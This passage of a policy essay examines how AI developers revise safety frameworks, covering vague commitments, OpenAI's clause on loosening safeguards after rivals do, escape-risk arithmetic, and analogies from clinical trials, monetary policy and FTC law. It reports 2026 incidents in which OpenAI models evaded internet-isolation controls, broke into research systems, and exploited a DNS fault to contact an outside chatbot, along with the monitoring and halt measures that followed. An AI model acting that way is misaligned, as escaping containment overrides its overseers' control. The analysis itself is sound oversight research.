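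The rule has limits even in contract law. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the US Supreme Court described it as a last resort for when the usual methods of interpretation fail. It also protects the other party to a contract, and the public has no contract with OpenAI. If applied too eagerly to safety policies, it could force a company to spend weeks on a safeguard that nobody thinks useful, or encourage it to promise less. These are good reasons not to treat every doubtful phrase as a strict duty, but they are weaker when a company has left a phrase vague for months and settles its meaning only once a model depends on it. The rule would also give companies a reason to fix unclear passages early, before they know which reading would suit them.

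### The reply that no drafter foresees every model

Companies can fairly reply that nobody can write a policy that fits every future model. OpenAI finished its policy ten months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the policy warned that the company's approach to long-range autonomy was still developing. If every gap required a formal amendment, staff would spend their time on drafting instead of safety. A sensible reading by people who know the model may also protect the public better than a literal one.

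The reply fits some of these disputes better than others. OpenAI's drafters had considered models that combine cyber skills with autonomy, since they mentioned the combination in the same table row as the disputed safeguard. xAI is very unlikely to have been surprised by a coding model whose card it published six days after the framework. Google had used a broad phrase, "material increase in performance", which could cover improvements that nobody had predicted. A company that chooses a broad standard to cover unexpected developments should not narrow it when one occurs.

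Even when a rule has a real gap, a company can say so before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules first if they were unclear. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that the California law lets companies write their own plans and change them as needed, and mainly requires them to follow the plans and describe them honestly. OpenAI's note was only three sentences long. If OpenAI had published it as an amendment a week before the release, it would still have been changing its rules after seeing results, but critics could have objected while there was time to add the safeguards or gather better evidence about the model's autonomy.

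## Rules that loosen if rivals loosen, and rules tightened after incidents

A company can't foresee every model, but it can state in advance when it will relax a rule. OpenAI did this in April 2025 by adding a clause about less careful competitors to its Preparedness Framework. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their rules at very short notice. Both kinds of change are hard to reconcile with the view that a safety policy should never change late.

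### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in a risk category if another developer builds or releases a system that is High or Critical in that category without comparable safeguards. The first version of the framework, from 2023, had no such clause.

OpenAI set conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this claim.

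*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, found that at least six of thirteen published policies compare a company's own risk with that of its competitors' models. OpenAI's conditions are among the strictest. Anthropic's October 2024 exception, by contrast, did not require it to stay safer than the rival. Meta includes the comparison in its threshold, counting a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that two equally dangerous models could both fall below the threshold, since neither would be necessary for the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

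### When one company's added risk is small

The clause relies on marginal risk, the difference a model makes to risk compared with a baseline. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. Williams and colleagues think the concept is generally sensible, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

The case for loosening rules when rivals loosen theirs is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, Larch's filters only send him there. Larch then spends time and money on a safeguard that protects almost nobody, and may lose customers to its less careful rival.

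This assumes the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gains nothing from using both. Suppose ten groups want help with a weapon, and all have heard of Larch but only six have heard of the rival. When the rival drops its filters, six groups get help. If Larch follows, all ten do. Larch would have no reliable way to learn that the number was six.

OpenAI would also have to assess a model it did not build. In May 2025 Anthropic had not determined whether its own Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, and judging a competitor's model from its published scores is harder. Companies keep some of their safeguards secret, so a rival's model may look less protected than it is. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate the rival's capabilities and underrate its safeguards, because both errors make the clause easier to invoke.

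The argument for loosening safety rules when rivals loosen theirs is weak for accidents. If one company's model gives dangerous health advice and a second company releases a similar model, more people are exposed and more are harmed. Models that might escape their developers' control also add to the risk, since each is a separate source of danger.

Suppose that Larch and four other firms each run a model whose chance of escaping control each year is 0.1% with full safeguards and 1% without them. The five chances are independent.

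| Firms that have dropped full safeguards | Chance of at least one escape in a year | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | |
| 1 | 1.4% | 2.8 times as high |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 3.2% | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 4.0% | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.2 times |

Each firm adds slightly less than one percentage point to the risk of an escape, which it might call small, but together they make an escape almost ten times as likely. The proportional increase also shrinks with each firm. The first nearly triples the risk, while the fifth raises it by only about 20% and so has the best excuse, even though it adds almost exactly as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company's defection leads the others to lower their safeguards at about the same time.

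OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would not help much here. If the four later firms each kept their risk at 0.9%, just below the first firm's 1%, the total would still reach 4.5%. The condition about overall risk could help more, depending on what "meaningfully" means. Read strictly, it would bar the second firm from loosening at all, because that would raise the total from 1.4% to 2.3%. Measuring every increase from the 0.5% that existed before anyone loosened would also help. But OpenAI describes the rival's conduct as raising the "baseline risk", which suggests that it would measure from the higher level.

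Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They add that loosening its safeguards could expose an AI company to lawsuits, since a company that once adopted a safeguard can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. Some courts also hold a company liable when others would have caused the same injury anyway. For example, if a worker breathes in asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have made him ill, some jurisdictions would hold all five mine operators liable, even though each could argue that its own precautions would not have saved him.

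### Whether advance notice is enough

Suppose Larch's January policy had included a similar clause, allowing it to require 20 hours of outside attack on its own filters instead of 100 if a rival sold a model scoring above 50% without filters. When Larch uses the clause on 6 March, it does not change its policy, so there is no question about which version governs the release. The hospital group that chose Larch's model in January could have read the clause first. Larch's conduct also matches its declared rule, as Fuller demands, and the objection to retroactivity largely disappears.

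The objection that Larch judges its own case still stands, because Larch decides both whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and when to look. It has little reason to study its competitors' filters while its own model scores 40%, but a strong reason once the model scores 56% and its own filters aren't ready. A company's own results can therefore lead it to invoke a clause that formally depends on a rival's conduct.

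Notice, like the British government's letter to Burmah Oil, also weakens the original promise. Readers of OpenAI's framework know that the company may reduce its safeguards if a competitor does, but not by how much, because the only limit is how far the competitor goes. The clause doesn't require a delay between the public acknowledgement and a release that relies on it. OpenAI's warning in 2025 also doesn't make people who never chose to bear the risk any safer.

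Even so, the clause is better than the three-sentence note that OpenAI relied on for GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the clause, OpenAI would have needed evidence about an identifiable rival, a public admission that it was lowering its requirements, and an argument about overall risk that outsiders could challenge.

### OpenAI tightens its rules, August to November 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

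On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to more training and testing. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

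In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

OpenAI's actions in August were partly compliance with an existing rule. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold. The framework is a little weaker than that, and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which could mean a pause but need not. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools once it thought the model might be Critical, before it confirmed the designation on 1 September in its *Path to Astra*. With GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, it had treated a lack of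 evidence as a reason to do less.

A smaller incident led to the next pause. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an AI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September by exploiting a fault in the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. If the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, that was much longer than the August rule allowed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent blocks.

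During that pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and says the framework that would codify these practices is still being prepared.

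OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest statement of the new rules. 日本時事新聞 reports that the document divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researcher's own program has a stop function. That limit does not include the time staff take to decide to give the order.

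### Anthropic slows down, November 2026

In August Anthropic had taken the opposite position from OpenAI. Axios reported that Anthropic believed it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several steps to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next generation of models from November to January. It would spend at least six weeks improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, improved. It would wait 14 days after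 training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at building better ones.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. But it came a few weeks after Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up research, so the 14-day wait looks like a response to that finding. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Amodei proposed a longer waiting period, set by law, of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

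These steps complicate Kaplan's argument in February that Anthropic stopping alone would help nobody. Nine months later, the company postponed a training run without waiting for its competitors. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay does not prove Karnofsky wrong, since he feared a pause might last years, but it suggests that Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause briefly. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is little evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

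### Rules in a policy and rules in a post

Most of the new measures are outside the companies' formal policies.

| Measure | Where the company set it out | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards while it develops a Critical model | Preparedness Framework | A new version of the framework |
| OpenAI's conditions for loosening after a rival does | Preparedness Framework | A new version of the framework |
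| OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts | Post of 18 August | A decision by management |
| OpenAI's offline training, stage reviews and 35-second halt | Post of 18 November | A decision by management |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's hold on general release | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's judgement that its classifiers have improved enough |
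| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Amodei's essay, as an experiment | A decision by management |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the steps as voluntary and unilateral, and wrote that Anthropic hoped "to formalize" them over time. Until it does, Anthropic can withdraw them without approval from its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no redline would show the change. Anthropic's promise to pause, made in version 1.0 of its policy, was much harder to drop because doing so required a new version and provoked months of argument.

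There are good reasons to start informally. OpenAI was still learning which controls worked, and it found another hole in its containment about a month after announcing stricter ones. If it had written the August rules into the framework, it might have needed to amend them almost immediately. The 14-day wait is also untested and may prove too short or have no effect. But the measures must eventually become formal if outsiders are to rely on them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic now favours a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety improves to match. Until February, the company had promised something close to this on its own.

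### Whether tightening needs notice

The main argument for letting companies tighten rules without notice is that tightening can be urgent. If OpenAI had given 30 days' notice in September before cutting off its agents' route to the internet, the route would have stayed open during that time. Loosening is rarely as urgent, since waiting usually just means a later release. Tightening also puts the burden on the company itself, so outsiders have less reason to suspect that it has misread the evidence in its own favour.

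Customers may disagree. eWeek expected OpenAI's pauses to mean longer release cycles for businesses and consumers, some of whom will have made plans around a model that now arrives late. Like the prisoners in *Findlay*, customers can expect only fair treatment under whatever policy is in force. OpenAI and Anthropic had not promised them the next model by a certain date in their safety policies. Anthropic also left its existing products alone, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

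A customer who already depends on a model has a better claim. Suppose that on 20 March Larch adds a filter so strict that the hospital group can no longer ask about infectious diseases. Doctors lose overnight a tool they were using on patients. If Larch has just learned that its model helps people make weapons, it may be right to act at once, but it owes the hospital an explanation and, if possible, a safe substitute. If the danger is months away, it should give notice first. Anthropic recognised the problem in version 1.0, when it promised to keep supplying its partners with older models during a pause.

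Staff lose something too. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. Some presumably joined to build models. But employers reassign people all the time, and a researcher whose project stops for two weeks has not been wronged much.

Tightening a rule is still unfair if the company uses the new version to judge what its staff have already done. Suppose Larch lowers its threshold to 40% for every model released since 1 January, then disciplines the manager who approved a model that scored 45% in February. She followed the rule in force at the time. Disciplining her would put a new burden on a past act, which is the classic kind of retroactivity that *Landgraf* guards against. Larch could protect the public just as well by applying the 40% threshold from now on and adding filters to the February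 model.

Letting a company tighten its rules before announcing the change, but requiring advance notice to loosen them, is a sound default for future conduct. The company still has to disclose the stricter rules later, because outsiders can't hold it to a rule they have never seen. It also has to give advance notice of any looser rule, even if most of the changes in the same document are stricter. OpenAI wants its rewritten framework to bring its new safeguards together and to "better reflect the capabilities of future models". If a version added monitoring but also raised a threshold, OpenAI would need to give advance notice of the higher threshold.

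Ending a temporary measure is the most awkward case. When Anthropic resumes general releases, it will loosen a rule that people had begun to count on. Yet if it had to give three months' notice before lifting a hold, it would be more hesitant to impose one, and the public could get fewer voluntary pauses. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that how long these efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

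A company can avoid most of this difficulty by stating at the start what will end the measure. It can then lift a hold without notice once it meets the condition, because it is only applying the rule it announced. Lifting the hold earlier would be a loosening like any other. Anthropic has stated part of such a condition by tying its hold to better classifiers. If it also said how many attacks the classifiers must stop, and in whose test, outsiders could tell whether it had met the condition or lifted the hold early.

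## What later changes do to commitments in clinical trials and monetary policy

Stating a condition in advance is less useful if the company can change it later. Medical researchers and economists have long studied this problem. Medical researchers worry that people running a trial will see the results and then choose the measure that makes them look best. Economists worry that a government will drop a promise once people have acted on it, even if the government made it sincerely. Both worries apply to Larch's amendment of 6 March, which raised a threshold from 50% to 60% after a score of 56%.

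### Choosing the outcome before the trial

Researchers testing a drug usually measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, and pain on several dates. They judge the drug mainly by one, the primary outcome or endpoint, and call most of the others secondary. Preregistration means recording these choices in a public, time-stamped registry before the trial starts. The United States and many other countries require it by law.

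Outcome switching, which means replacing a trial's planned outcome with a different one, can make a useless drug appear to work. By convention, researchers call a result significant if a useless drug would produce one at least that good less than 5% of the time. Suppose researchers test a useless drug and measure 20 unrelated outcomes. If they chose one in advance, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding that the drug works. If they choose the best of the 20 after seeing the results, the chance is 64%, or 1 − 0.95²⁰.

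If the plan is vague, researchers can change a trial's endpoint without any visible switch. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, gives the example of an HIV trial whose endpoint is listed as "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells. That could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, a doubling, or a rise of at least 50 cells.

### What the COMPare project found

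In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) at the University of Oxford checked whether researchers report the outcomes they planned. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a standard under which researchers report every planned outcome and declare and explain any change. The team compared each published article with the trial's protocol (its written plan) from before the start or, if they couldn't find one, with a registry entry. If they found an undeclared difference, they sent the journal a correction letter and put their working online.

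Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. In 13 trials, they left out at least one primary outcome. They also added 365 new outcomes, about five per trial, without saying they were new.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
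| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish its letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter. Its editors said any interested reader could compare an article with the trial's protocol and registration. That comparison had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. The editors also said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, although the journal's articles contained an average of three undeclared new ones.

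The editors of *Annals* replied, correctly, that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". But COMPare counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had declared it, whatever their reasons for the change. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it began and disclosed the additions.

The total of 58 letters somewhat overstates the problem, because one undeclared secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter. But the team also cites a review of 27 earlier studies in which the median study found discrepancies in the primary outcomes of 31% of trials. Eight of those studies examined the effect on the results, and found that switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. More recently, *Incidence of Primary End Point Changes* found that researchers had changed the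 primary endpoint in 19% of 755 late-stage cancer trials after the trials had started. In 70% of those cases, they did not report the change in a published article.

So a public record of the original promise does not prevent undeclared changes. Someone has to compare the later version with the original, and someone with authority has to care about the result. Anthropic's redlines, which mark the changes between versions, save readers much of the work of comparing them.

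### How researchers amend a trial properly

Researchers may change their plans during a trial. They write a dated amendment that gives their reasons, update the registry and the plan for analysing the data, and declare the change when they publish. Under international guidelines for good clinical practice, they normally need an ethics committee's approval before making the change. They may go ahead without waiting for approval only to protect patients from an immediate hazard, much as an AI company might need to tighten its rules without notice.

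*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) describes eczema trials designed to detect a difference of 3 points on a symptom scale, because earlier work with hospital patients suggested that smaller differences did not matter. When new evidence suggested that they might, the researchers lowered the figure to 2.5 and raised the target number of participants from 200 to 303. Readers have little reason to be suspicious of the amendment, since the evidence came from outside the trials and the change gave the researchers more work.

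Changing an endpoint needs more care. Evans asks where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed the trial's own data, and who is making the decision. The best time to make the change is before the researchers learn which patients received which treatment (unblinding). The committee that monitors a trial may already have seen interim results, so Evans prefers outside advisers who have not. Even combined figures for all the patients can reveal too much, because if nearly everyone is recovering, the new treatment must be working fairly well. A doctor may also guess the result from watching her own patients, just as a company can guess a finished model's score from a half-trained one.

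In the Post-CABG trial, researchers compared two ways of lowering blood fats in patients who had undergone heart bypass surgery, examining their arteries at the start and again after five years. The researchers deliberately began without a primary endpoint and defined it between the two examinations, when no results could influence them. Evans does not recommend this in general, but accepts that the choice was independent of the data.

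People can dispute a change to a clinical trial even when the trial's protocol allowed for it. In January 2018 the researchers running ISCHEMIA, a seven-year trial of treatments for heart disease, changed its primary endpoint 11 months before they expected to finish. They had planned to count heart attacks and deaths from cardiovascular disease, and now added three other events, such as hospital admission for heart failure. Their 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to recommend this kind of change if the two groups together had fewer events than expected. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* argued that following the patients for longer would have been better, because it would have preserved the original question. The paper also noted that the full 2012 protocol appeared on the public registry only in February 2018. Readers of the registry therefore could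 not see the clause allowing the change until after the researchers had made it.

### Why it matters what the decision-makers had seen

Suppose the researchers with 20 outcomes replace the fourth with the seventeenth. If they haven't seen the results, their chance of a false positive is still 5%, because they can't know which outcome will look better. If they have, they may have chosen the seventeenth because it was the best of the 20, and the chance could be as high as 64%. The amended protocol is the same in both cases, and the stated reason may be too, so a reader who doesn't know what the researchers had seen has to allow for the higher figure.

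Making a change before seeing the results removes less bias when an AI company raises a threshold than when a trial switches endpoints. A blind switch of endpoints is about as likely to hurt a drug as to help it, but a higher threshold makes release easier whatever the model scores. If Larch had moved from 50% to 60% on 16 February, before any test, it might still have been preparing for a model it expected to be strong. But it could not have set the new threshold just high enough to let through a model that scored 56%. It would also have had to accept public criticism for loosening its policy before knowing whether it needed to.

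### Why a sincere promise can fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that policymakers can get worse results by making the best decision at each moment than by following a fixed rule, even when they are honest, well informed and want what the public wants. This work helped Kydland and Prescott win the 2004 Nobel prize in economics.

One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, building the defences is better than letting the houses flood. People foresee this and build. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the announced policy was best in advance but stopped being best after people had acted.

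Inflation can work in the same way. Employers and workers agree on wages according to the inflation they expect, and then the central bank decides how much inflation there will be. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people. Kydland and Prescott write this as

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

where u is unemployment, x is actual inflation, xᵉ is expected inflation, u* is the unemployment rate when people's expectations are correct, and λ is a positive number for how strongly unemployment responds to a surprise.

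Suppose u* is 5% and λ is 0.5. If people expect no inflation and the bank creates 4%, unemployment falls to 3%. Suppose also that the bank would stop at 4%, because more inflation would do more harm than good. People know this, so they expect 4% and set wages to match. If the bank then keeps prices stable, unemployment rises to 7%. It therefore creates the 4%, and the country has the same 5% unemployment it would have had with stable prices, but with 4% inflation as well.

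Larch's promise can fail in the same way. In January it is worth making because it reassures customers and legislators. By March the hospital group has chosen Larch's model and the legislature has turned to other matters, so even a manager who made the promise sincerely may conclude that releasing the new model is now best. Outsiders who foresee this will trust the promise less from the start, which also hurts a company that would have kept it. The sincerity of Anthropic's staff in 2023 was therefore weak evidence that the commitment to pause would last.

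### Commitment against flexibility

An unbreakable rule would solve this problem but leave a central bank unable to respond to a crisis. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Average inflation would be lower, but unemployment would swing more when something unexpected hit the economy. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann added a power for the government to override the banker, with a penalty for using it. The penalty outweighs the benefit of overriding except in an extreme crisis, when the banker gives way because the government would otherwise override. Similarly, the British Treasury can give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it.

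Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, concluded that a country needs a stricter or more independent central bank if the temptation to inflate is strong, and a less strict or independent one if its economy suffers large shocks. AI companies face both strong temptation and large shocks, so the theory gives no simple answer for them.

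Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model the trade-off with a person who wants to save but is tempted to spend. She divides her money y between spending s now and savings k for later, so s + k cannot exceed y. When she plans ahead, she values each division at

θU(s) + W(k)

but when the time comes to spend, she values it at

θU(s) + βW(k)

Here U(s) is the satisfaction she gets from spending now, and W(k) is the satisfaction she gets from her savings later. θ (theta) is how urgently she needs money now. She learns θ only when the time comes, and nobody else can observe it. β (beta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives the future when tempted. At β = 1 she has no temptation, and at β = 0.5 she counts the future at half its value.

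A person who is never tempted to overspend should leave all her options open. If she is tempted but her needs never vary, she should fix her spending in advance. If her needs vary but others can verify them, she can write a plan that allows more spending when, say, she has a large medical bill. The choice is difficult when she is tempted, her needs vary, and only she knows what they are.

The best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. Everyone whose need to spend is above some level saves only that minimum, because they would otherwise spend more than their earlier selves wanted, whatever their need. The best amount of freedom depends on how much needs vary relative to the temptation to spend. Suppose the need, θ, can only be 0.8 or 1.2. If β, which is lower when temptation is stronger, is below 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, the best plan fixes one amount for both cases.

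Amador and colleagues assume that the person can't break her plan. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies governments that can break their borrowing limits and take a penalty. In 2015, 92 countries had fiscal rules, and governments comply with such limits only about half the time. Halac and Yared found that limits should be looser if the available penalties are weak. If extreme shocks are also rare enough, the best limit is one that the government will break when such a shock hits, so a breach doesn't always mean that the rule has failed.

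### What it should cost to override a rule

Suppose that over several years Larch's policy requires it to hold back ten models. Releasing any one of them without filters does 10 units of harm to society. The benefit of releasing a model immediately is θ, which only Larch can observe. For six of the models θ is 6, for three it is 9, and for one it is 20, perhaps because doctors need that model in an epidemic. Only the release of the model with a θ of 20 has a benefit greater than its harm.

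Under commercial pressure, Larch counts only half the harm (β = 0.5), so it treats the harm as 5 units. Each override also causes a loss of c, which might be lost trust or months of staff time spent justifying the decision. Like the penalties in Halac and Yared's model, this loss falls on society as well as on Larch. An override is worthwhile for society if θ is more than 10 + c, but Larch will override whenever θ is more than 5 + c.

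| Cost c of each override | Models Larch releases early | Benefits minus harm | Total cost of overriding | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All ten | −17 | 0 | −17 |
| 2 | The three with θ = 9 and the one with θ = 20 | +7 | 8 | −1 |
| 5 | The one with θ = 20 | +10 | 5 | +5 |
| 14 | The one with θ = 20 | +10 | 14 | −4 |
| 20 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If c is 0, the rule has no effect. At 2, the rule stops the six least useful releases but not the three in the middle, and overriding it uses up more than the gain. At 5, Larch overrides the rule only in the epidemic, when society would want it to. At 14, Larch still overrides it in the epidemic, because 20 is more than 19, but c now exceeds the gain of 10. At 20, the rule is absolute and doctors don't get the model in time.

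The best penalty here is slightly more than 4, just enough to deter the releases worth 9. If Larch counted only a fifth of the harm, deterring them would take a penalty of at least 7, and outsiders don't know how much of the harm Larch counts. A fine paid to the public would leave more room for error, since it moves money instead of destroying value, and any fine between 4 and 15 would give a net result of +10. But *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of the earlier paper's results and showed that wasteful penalties can be part of the best arrangement.

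A high cost of going back on promises also affects which promises people make. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) describes this cost as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong exchange-rate commitments. If overriding cost Larch 20, it might have set its threshold at 90% in January, or set none. The cost can also change over time. According to Halac and Yared, Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration kept ignoring the rule despite criticism.

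Requiring approval for a change can take the place of a penalty for making it. In *Optimal fiscal limits with overrides*, Coate and Milton (2019) analyse a tax limit that a politician can exceed only if the citizen agrees. An AI company could ask its customers to approve changes to its safety commitments, but most of the people its models endanger are not customers.

### Where the comparisons break down

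Central banks make the same kind of decision several times a year, and official statistics show what happened to prices, so the public can learn within a few years whether a bank keeps its word. An AI company may reach a given threshold only once. If the main penalty for overriding a commitment is lost trust, it deters companies that will need trust later but may not deter one that expects a single release to put it permanently ahead. Bias is also harder to detect with so few cases. Researchers learned that outcome switching favours statistically significant results by comparing many trials, but AI companies have made too few amendments for a similar comparison to show much.

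Medicine also has authorities that can reject a change. The Physicians' Health Study tested aspirin, with deaths from any cause as the primary endpoint. The monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce total deaths, although there was evidence that it prevented heart attacks. Evans reports that the US Food and Drug Administration did not approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks because that was not the planned primary endpoint. No comparable body approves an AI company's thresholds in advance or can reject a different test afterwards.

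The measure a trial originally chose can be wrong. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* names several diseases for which scientists have recently changed their minds about the right endpoint, including COVID-19 and dengue. Its statistical method works only if the trial's own data did not influence the change. AI companies will often be unable to meet that condition, because the best evidence that a threshold is wrong may come from the model that has just reached it. A rule that strictly barred companies from acting on such evidence would then keep bad thresholds in force.

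Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, favoured combining a simple, verifiable rule with some discretion when policymakers understand the economy poorly and must act before they know more. AI companies are in a fairly similar position, but a simple, verifiable rule can still measure the wrong thing, as xAI's limit on lying appears to have done.

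## What the law requires when a company changes its published policy

A business that publishes a promise and then rewrites it may break the law, even though no authority has to approve an AI company's new threshold. American regulators dealt with this problem under consumer law long before any statute mentioned AI safety policies.

### The Gateway Learning case

Gateway Learning sold reading and maths products for children under the name Hooked on Phonics. It promised in its website's privacy policy not to "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal details without their explicit consent, and not to give anyone details about children under 13. It also promised to notify customers of any material change and let them opt out.

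In April 2003 Gateway began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with the age range and sex of their children. On 20 June it replaced the promise with a statement that it might give customers' details to "reputable companies", and it kept renting out the details it already had. It stopped around 1 July, having earned $4,608.

In *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, made three charges against Gateway. Two were for deception, because Gateway had rented out customers' details after promising not to, and had posted a new policy without indicating that anything had changed. The other was for unfairness, because Gateway applied the new policy to details it had collected under the old one. A practice is unfair if it is likely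 to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The injury here was modest. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) describes it as unwanted post and telemarketing calls.

The unfairness charge is the most relevant to safety policies. Gateway could have faced it even if it had rented out nothing before 20 June, and even though its old policy had warned that the terms might change.

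Gateway settled without admitting it had broken the law. Under the FTC's final order, it could not share details collected before 20 June 2003 unless the customer actively agreed. It also needed customers' active agreement before applying any later material change to details it had already collected, and it had to hand over the $4,608. The FTC called this its first case over a material change to a privacy policy, but because Gateway settled, no court tested the FTC's reasoning.

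Gateway's new policy was not strictly retroactive by the definitions used for Larch, because it governed only future rentals and did not make those of April and May compliant. The FTC still called it retroactive because customers had already handed over their details and could not take them back. The hospital group that chose Larch's model in January is in a similar position if it can't easily switch to another.

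Twenty years later the FTC applied the same reasoning to companies that wanted customers' data for training AI. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warned that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the agency's warning against telling consumers about a change only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The guidance concerned privacy and data, and VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* described it as late even for those issues.

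### Why a safety policy fits less easily

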